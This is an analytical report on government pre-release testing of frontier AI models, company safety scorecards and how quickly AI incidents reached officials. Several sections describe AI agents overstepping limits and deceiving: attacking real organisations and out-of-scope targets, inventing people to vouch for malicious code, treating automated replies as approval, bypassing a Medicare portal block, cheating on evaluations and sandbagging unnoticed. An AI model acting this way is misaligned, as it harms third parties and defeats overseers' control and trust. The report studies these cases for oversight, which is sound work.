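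Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested two models and identified them publicly. They published their results on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The institutes tested the models before release but published the results afterwards. Anthropic had launched its model in October, and OpenAI had launched o1 about two weeks before the report on it.

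The best evidence that testing leads to repairs comes from 2025, when both institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards. CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. Anthropic let both institutes attack early versions of its filters before deploying them.

Safeguards improved over this period. UK AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours on a later generation of models. This was a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025. Every system still had some weakness, and protection varied between companies.

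It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from government testing, because companies had their own reasons to strengthen their filters and there is no comparable untested developer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute worked with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use, and the 2025 repairs partly support this claim. But in February 2026 UK AISI described an automated attack that worked even against the best-defended systems. The time a skilled team needs to break a safeguard may therefore be a poor guide to how long it would last.

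### How quickly models learned to take over a network

Most of the results UK AISI published in 2026 concern hacking. Its main tool is the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended company. The attack on it has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower adds systems that run industrial equipment. Zero Energy imitates a better-defended company that does sensitive research.

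| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved | – |
| GPT-5.5, spring | 2 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, December | – | – | Not solved |
| GPT-6 Astra, December | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | – | – | 12 of 12 |

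Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate, shorter expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025.

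The institute treated the test as evidence that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but not that it could beat a competent security team. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it and was not penalized for setting off alarms.

In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, the rise could easily be luck. Two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, so a real improvement is more likely.

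Comparisons between companies need similar care. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average scores on expert tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Although GPT-5.5 did slightly better on these short tasks, it finished The Last Ones less often. The Mythos Preview score is also lower than the 73% the institute published in April.

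The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped with the work, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security. Although nobody had planted a way in, GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded every time. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

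GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute gave the models an objective but no guidance on how to achieve it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which no model had done on the earlier ranges.

The institute listed many caveats. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, though they still had no login details, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

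The NCSC took the result seriously but did not treat it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

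OpenAI responded by describing its safeguards, since the test had found no fault to repair. It said that the institute had tested a pre-launch version, and that the public version had stricter protections and required extra vetting for wider access, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If those protections work, most customers can't use the ability that the institute measured, but the Zero Energy result doesn't show whether they work.

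### When agents went beyond their instructions

UK AISI has also tested whether models respect the limits of a task, and it found its most striking evidence by accident. In July 2026 it was comparing an older range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

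Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. At least one such action occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3% of Sol's 35. These rates are weaker evidence than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

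In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but it thought harm was narrowly avoided in several cases because the outcome depended on somebody being alert. Seven months earlier, its trends report had found no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

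The test's design was partly responsible for the agents' misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. The agents' instructions also didn't forbid deceiving people or limit internet use to downloads. But OpenAI pointed out that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. Some agents also misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The runs are therefore good evidence that the behaviour is possible, but they don't reliably indicate how often it would happen elsewhere.

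This time UK AISI, the tester, had the most to fix. It began adding controls on internet access to its ranges, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. By December it was running Zero Energy with the internet off. In August OpenAI promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. The promise was sensible after what happened in July, but it also gives developers a respectable reason to attach conditions to access.

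#### The disagreement over Astra

OpenAI had also promised in August that government agencies would test GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI tested it before its release on 3 September, in a simulation with the anti-hacking filters turned off. Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the task's scope. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

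The institute then rewrote the instructions so that only listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. When OpenAI ran both models on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on its internal work, Astra was flagged roughly half as often for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

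Both findings could be correct, because a model could improve on average and still become more dangerous in the rare situations where an attack would help it finish a task. OpenAI's simulation covered much of its staff's ordinary work, while UK AISI used lessons from earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of failure. Astra is also a better hacker than Sol, so it would complete more attacks even if the two models attempted them equally often. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because UK AISI found that Astra's unsanctioned attack activity was more frequent as well as more successful.

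This is probably the clearest case of government testing finding something that a company's own tests did not. Someone who read only OpenAI's headline claim would have thought the problem was shrinking. The case also counts against the suspicion that UK AISI softens its findings, at least its public ones, to protect its access.

OpenAI did not keep the finding secret. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a note on the launch, mentioned that UK AISI had seen Astra pursue out-of-scope attacks in a minority of cases. On 9 September, OpenAI also amended the system card to explain that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The institute then published its own post, with the comparison between models, on 28 September.

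### How far officials can rely on a result

Time is a serious constraint. Twelve runs at GPT-6 Astra's median speed would take about 21 days if done one after another. An institute can shorten this by running several at once, but it has to build tests like Zero Energy, which took five months, before a model arrives, and officials must guess how difficult to make them. UK AISI's account of Mythos Preview gives the computing budget for each attempt but not how many days the institute had the model, so outsiders can't judge how rushed the work was.

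That budget was 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so the institute expected that an attacker with more money could do better. It also warned that its Zero Energy results were a minimum, since better tools or a human helper might raise them.

Officials may also be testing the wrong version of a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that Mythos Preview had an early internal version and a much stronger version from April, which Anthropic gave to selected partners. Some outsiders who had seen results for the early version concluded, correctly for that version, that it was barely better than GPT-5.5 at hacking. Institutes usually benefit from receiving a model early, but they run the same risk of assessing something weaker than the product.

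The model's own behaviour is another source of error. The institute's main reservation about its September result was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in a test when instructed to, without the company's monitors noticing. In July UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Scores can therefore understate or overstate a model's abilities unless testers read through what it did.

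Developers can also learn the results before the public does. This is plainly right when the results reveal a weakness in a safeguard, but seeing findings about capability or behaviour early mainly helps a company prepare its explanation. UK AISI could reduce this advantage by publishing its results on launch day, but it would then have less time to check them, and the errors in its July and December tests suggest that checking matters.

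The institute also chooses what to publish. Outsiders can't tell how many models it has tested but never written about, or whether the unpublished results were dull, alarming or embarrassing to a partner. Its published work is therefore a poor basis for estimating how safe unreleased models are in general, though it is a good record of particular findings.

UK AISI cannot stop a release, whatever its tests find. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra after the institute had seen it attack targets outside its task, and released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before the public learned about Zero Energy. The institute has influence through others who act on its findings. It shared the Zero Energy findings with the prime minister before he called for a clear line to keep AI under human control, and the NCSC relied on its report when telling organisations that any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably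 out of date.

### Why CAISI stopped publishing

The United States has published much less, releasing only a few of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations. In early June, days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. The official reason was national security, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). CAISI's last public evaluation before the directive was of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, according to NIST.

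A reasonable argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on an unreleased American model could show a foreign intelligence service which model is worth stealing and how to use it. Such a report might also reveal part of the result from the NSA's classified benchmark.

But this doesn't justify withholding everything. The centre's own NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, describes the national security evaluations the centre leads as unclassified. Officials could publish them without the sensitive details, roughly as UK AISI did with its Astra results.

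Objections came from both parties. In a letter to the White House on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported the NSA's role in testing and argued that the agency could work alongside CAISI (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and American developers.

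#### The exception for Chinese models

CAISI still published some assessments. In July it released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

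Even these reports had become narrower, according to Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study that subject and, "as appropriate", publish the results. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements and what justified blocking its reports, and requested answers by 1 September.

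The public therefore gets unflattering government findings about Chinese models and almost nothing about American ones. This benefits American developers, which is a reason to suspect regulatory capture. The reason may also be legitimate confidentiality. Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3, so it had little left to protect, while a report on an unreleased American model could reveal real secrets. That explanation is less convincing once an American model is on sale.

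CAISI's small budget doesn't explain the halt either. It is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That might explain slow or infrequent reports, but not an instruction to stop. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the AP that officials should explain such consequential decisions in public. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

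Without reports on American models, outsiders can't check whether CAISI tested a particular product, which version it received, what it found or whether the developer fixed a weakness before launch. They also can't look for mistakes in CAISI's methods or make the kind of comparison that British publication made possible with Astra. If only American officials test a model, as with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September, the public has to rely on the developer's account.

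## Scored comparisons of companies, large and small

Governments have published so few reports that comparisons of developers have to rely mainly on what the companies themselves publish. Several groups have scored companies on this material. Their scorecards include companies that no safety institute is known to have tested before a release, so they are the best starting point for asking whether large developers disclose more than small ones.

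### Checking the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies kept the eight voluntary commitments they made under Biden. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them: the 15 that signed in 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

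Four of the indicators deal with information sharing.

| Indicator | Companies that met it | Usual basis for the point |
|---|---|---|
| Joins a forum for shared standards and practices | 16 of 16 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Membership of an industry body that exchanges non-public information |
| Joins a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
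| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 | A testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, because of the agreements they signed in August 2024. Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that a company gave officials something it had not made public. Testifying to Congress, selling AI systems to an agency or answering an investigator was not enough.

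Companies did better at sharing with competitors, but the evidence for this is thin. Joining the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, was usually enough for both middle indicators, but membership doesn't show that a company shared any particular information. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had exchanged information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. It did not disclose which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had described, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

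The companies averaged 53% across all 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The order at the top means little, since OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single indicator. One odd effect of the rubric is that Anthropic automatically received all four points for watermarking audio and images, worth 13 percentage points, because it makes no audio or image models.

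The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The first group had slightly more time to publish documents, but Wang and colleagues think the gap is more likely due to the commitments suiting what those companies were already doing. Signing early doesn't seem to explain the gap by itself. Inflection, the only July signatory that never joined the Frontier Model Forum, scored 37%, below the average for the later group. But Inflection is a single case, and an unusual one, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in early 2024.

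### How much "aim to" promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies on the promises in their safety frameworks, not on their actions. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

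Those scores are very low, even for a young industry that arguably shouldn't have to meet the standards of nuclear power. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what outsiders learn. Copying the best practices in that area would earn 75%, while the median was 20%.

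Google's framework shows how wording affects a grade. It says that if Google finds that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". Google could keep this promise without telling anyone, because it commits only to an aim and decides for itself which information is relevant, which authorities are appropriate and whether the risk is unmitigated. It therefore need not mention a danger that it believes its safeguards control. If Google promised to notify a named agency within three days, an official could check whether it had.

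Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development. This wording limits what a regulator can verify. A firmer promise would raise a company's grade, but it would also raise its legal risk under the state laws.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known scorecard, which gives companies school-style grades. The July 2026 edition covers nine developers and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

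The table gives each company's overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0, and its grade for information sharing. It also lists who tested the model that the index treated as the company's flagship.

| Developer | Overall score | Information sharing | Outside testers before release | Position on notifying governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | UK AISI | Reports incidents as California and EU law require |
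| OpenAI | 2.28 | B- | CAISI, UK AISI, private testers | No written policy for models above its own risk limit |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B- | Private testers | Aims to share |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Private testers | Summaries of internal-use risk, "as appropriate" |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | None | Written policy to notify the regulator |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | None found | Chinese law requires reports of unlawful content |
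| xAI | 0.65 | D | None named | None found |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | None found | Chinese law requires reports of unlawful content |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D- | None found | None found |

The last two columns don't match well. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk, yet it gave two governments' testers access to GPT-5.5 before release. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported having such a requirement, but it had commissioned no outside testing and has published no framework showing where its limit is. Z.ai would rank higher on policies alone, but an official would probably learn more from OpenAI.

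The survey also revealed details that companies seldom publish. The longest continuous access that any outside tester had to the model was between two and three weeks at both OpenAI and Google. OpenAI supplied a version without refusal training or filters, while Google switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. OpenAI also disclosed that its own staff were using the model widely before outside tests finished. None of the nine companies was found to have commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations for its flagship model.

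News coverage focused on broken promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Axios saw this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

The institute's campaigning affects what it measures. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing give companies credit for engaging with the institute's own projects. One covers answering its survey, and the other covers endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it is safe. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's signed.

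Answering the survey may also help a company by giving reviewers something to credit. xAI had answered in earlier years but did not in 2026, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta answered and rose from sixth to fourth, but it had also published a more detailed safety framework, so its rise can't be attributed to the survey alone. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, in which five of eight companies replied, compared with five of nine in 2026.

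The index and the framework study aren't independent of each other either. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the framework study, supplied indicators and evidence for the index's grades on frameworks, so the two scorecards could agree because they share a mistake.

### Openness about models and openness with officials

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, has a broader scope. Its 100 indicators measure how much developers disclose about what went into a model (such as data and computing power), what the model can do, and how people use it. The average score was 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. The organisers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall may exaggerate how much more secretive developers had become.

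The transparency index ranks companies very differently from the other studies. IBM came first with 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum were in the middle. IBM had scored only 53% in the White House study and had not earned the point for sharing with government. A company can therefore publish a great deal about how it built a model without having any known private channel to officials. The index is useful to customers and researchers but a poor guide to what a safety institute learns.

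### When confidential sharing looks like silence

OpenAI's answers to the survey show that graders who rely mostly on public evidence can miss a lot. OpenAI reported that a nondisclosure agreement covers pre-release results, and that some findings by CAISI and UK AISI remain internal because the institutes prefer it. This is OpenAI's account of what the institutes want, but it is consistent with CAISI's record.

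#### The 2024 dispute over British access

A dispute in Britain suggests how misleading the scores can be on this point. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let UK AISI test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. The institute had announced in February that it had begun pre-release testing. Both accounts could be true if the announcement referred to Google's models.

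The companies gave practical reasons. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to going through separate procedures in every country. The Financial Times had reported in February that developers wanted to know which tests the institute would run and how long they would take. These were fair questions for a new office, but the companies had just endorsed government testing at a summit and might have settled them sooner. Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June.

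Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave Google no point for sharing information with government, while OpenAI and Anthropic got one each. If Politico was right, the most forthcoming of these companies in early 2024 received the lowest score on this indicator. The researchers had no public document from Google comparable to the agreements the other two companies had announced, and their rules excluded press reports. They acknowledge that a company may keep a commitment without publishing evidence of it, and may not be free to reveal what it has given a government.

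#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was criticized next, for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. Google said that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. A short card appeared about three weeks later, and a fuller report followed at the end of April, when the public had already been using the model for a month.

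In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made at Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, and that UK AISI and others outside the company had rigorously tested Gemini 2.5. It did not say when this testing took place, and testing in April would have been much less useful to officials than testing before the release.

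A scorecard can fairly mark Google down for publishing the document late, because the public was using the model with no results to read, whatever officials had seen. The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, since a company can attach it to any launch. But the delay is not evidence that officials knew nothing.

#### What Mistral may have filed

The same problem could affect the lowest grades in the AI Safety Index. Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework but has not done so, which contributed to its failing grade. However, it has signed the European Code of Practice, and if the Code's safety duties apply to its models, the EU AI Office may have a framework that the graders couldn't see. Mistral would still have broken its promise to publish one.

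#### Credit for good intentions

Graders can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation. The framework study assesses what companies have written down, and the Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company with good lawyers and a careful policy team could score well on all of these measures while giving officials very little.

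Companies have objected more to what the scorecards leave out. After the index's July 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told the Guardian that its approach to safety went well beyond what the graders had captured. That was probably true, but Google controls most of the evidence that would prove it. A company could publish the date it gave a model to a government without revealing what the testers found. Anthropic has made some progress towards this kind of disclosure with a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

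Meta, by contrast, claimed to have met the White House commitment on sharing information with governments and companies by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. Wang and colleagues rejected this because they had already counted such material as public reporting. But Meta had a better case than its score suggests, because its leading models in 2024 were open-weight, so governments could download and test them.

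### Does size explain the scores?

The White House study allows a rough check on the theoretical prediction that large companies will disclose more. Ten of its 16 companies are large and publicly traded, and the other six were private and much smaller at the time. The table gives each group's average score.

| | Large listed companies | Smaller private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 71% (four companies) | 82% (two companies) |
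| Other signatories | 42% (six companies) | 39% (four companies) |

Members of the forum scored far higher than other companies, while size made little difference within either group. OpenAI and Anthropic outscored Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which were many times their size. Outside the forum, large companies scored only three points higher than small ones on average, or eight if Apple is excluded. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, but that seems long enough for a company with its resources to publish a few documents.

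The table exaggerates the effect of membership a little, because joining the forum could earn a company two points, about 7% of the total. The rest of the difference probably comes from building models at the frontier. Companies that do this get questions from ministers, journalists and their own staff about whether their models are dangerous. Adobe and Salesforce, whose products mostly serve offices and designers, get far fewer.

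The AI Safety Index also gives little support to the idea that a company's size affects its score. Alibaba is one of the largest technology companies in the world and Z.ai is a start-up, yet they finished 0.01 points apart. Anthropic, which is smaller than Google and Meta, scored well above both.

A better test would compare what companies spend on dealing with governments, but these scorecards don't count policy staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's global affairs team grew from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 by mid-2024. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety team had more than ten technical staff, working on tasks such as blocking jailbreaks. The two figures describe different jobs, so they can't be compared directly. Without similar counts for Mistral or DeepSeek, nobody can tell whether they are silent by choice or because they have no staff to write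 the documents.

Testing agreements don't closely track company size either. Meta, which is much richer than Anthropic, was not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI had announced by May 2026. For the index, Meta named eight outside organisations that it said had worked on its Muse Spark model, and all were non-governmental. xAI had an agreement but still received a failing grade in July.

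An institute also has some choice about which companies to approach. With a limited number of testers, it will want to test the most capable models first, and these mostly come from a few American companies. The lack of an announced agreement between Mistral and CAISI is therefore poor evidence that Mistral refused to cooperate.

#### Country, openness and age

The companies at the top of the index differ from those at the bottom in more than size. The four highest scorers have American owners and keep the weights of their flagship models private. The bottom five include all three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek) and Mistral, which is French. These four are also the developers in the index best known for open-weight models. Since none of them is American, the index can't separate the effect of openness from that of nationality.

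Nine companies are too few to rule out chance as the reason all three Chinese companies ranked in the bottom five. A random ranking would put them there about one time in eight. Chinese companies also report to their own authorities under rules that do not require public disclosure. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules, but they still had few company documents to grade.

The companies with failing grades are also the youngest. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023, hold the last three places. They come from three continents, and xAI's flagship model is closed while the other two companies release their weights. A young company may assign its first hires to building models and leave the paperwork until later. A random ranking would put the three youngest companies last only one time in 84. But a reader who checks country, openness, size and age in turn has a good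 chance of finding a striking pattern by chance, so the link with age is a hypothesis to test on later editions.

Meta's case comes closest to testing whether openness affects a company's grade. In April 2026 it replaced its open-weight flagship, Llama 4, with Muse Spark, which was not open-weight, and its grade then improved. But in the same period Meta also reorganised its AI leadership, rewrote its safety framework and answered the survey, any of which could account for the better grade.

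### Testing a model without asking

A government can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models after downloading their weights and running them on its own servers. DeepSeek could not limit the testing time or ask for changes to the report. CAISI found that one model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Part of this gap may come from the extra filters companies add when they run a model as an online service.

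CAISI has since tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and, with UK AISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Neither the AI Safety Index nor the White House study covers Moonshot, so outsiders can learn more about the company from the official assessment than from these scorecards.

Officials can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly, in some respects, than one they can access only through its developer. They can remove its safeguards themselves instead of asking the developer for a version with reduced safeguards. Because the downloaded weights don't change, officials can repeat a test a year later, and outside researchers can check the results on the same model. Scorecards that mainly grade documents give developers little credit for making this possible.

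But officials who find a dangerous ability in a model they have downloaded are usually too late to prevent a problem, because the developer cannot recall the copies that other people already have. The weights also don't contain the developer's test results, incident records or plans for the next model, so officials still need the developer, or someone who works there, to tell them about those.

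## How soon officials were told of incidents

Most of the known incidents happened in 2026, when AI agents from several developers got out of tests or training runs and into other organisations' computer systems. In the table, "unknown" means the accounts named in this section give no date.

| Case | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
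| Spies using Anthropic's Claude | By September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | During the investigation that followed | 13 November 2025, by Anthropic |
| Breaches during tests of Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Breaches during a Google test | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, when Google confirmed them |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
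| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July from Hugging Face; unknown from OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| US government sites (OpenAI) | Summer | Unknown | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI's models | Unknown | 29 July | Unknown | 4 August, by OpenAI |
| Breaches during tests of Meta's models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August, by Meta |

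### The Medicare statistics portal

Between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a Services Australia website that researchers use to look up aggregate figures. Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's national health insurance system.

The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The Medicare portal also blocked its access to some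 information, but the agent found a way around the block. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records.

Nobody at Services Australia appears to have noticed the breach. OpenAI found it after the Hugging Face attack in July, when it searched its old test and training runs for similar misbehaviour. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42am on 10 September, 83 days after the breach when both dates are in the same time zone. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days because it mixes an American date with an Australian one. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least the last 29 of the 83 days and may not have known before then.

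On 1 September, during those 29 days, Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that the breach did not come up. Either Altman knew about it and passed up an easy chance to tell the government, or news of an intrusion into a government system had not reached OpenAI's chief executive in at least 20 days. It would be useful for a regulator to know which, because the two problems call for different remedies.

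The five-paragraph email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. It described a "security vulnerability" in the portal, disclosed that an OpenAI model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, and offered a briefing. But it was framed and addressed like a routine bug report. OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to draft parts of it, Guardian Australia's source said, although people checked the final version.

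#### Nine more days in Canberra

Services Australia's cybersecurity team saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. A weekend passed before the team began checking the claim, and it confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute first heard about the breach nine days after the email.

The government was therefore responsible for about a tenth of the three months it took for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office. Officials could have fixed only that part of the delay by themselves. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia promptly told Australia's safety institute, whose staff would presumably have understood the email at once. A duty to notify "the government" would not have helped much if a company could satisfy it by writing to an inbox like this one.

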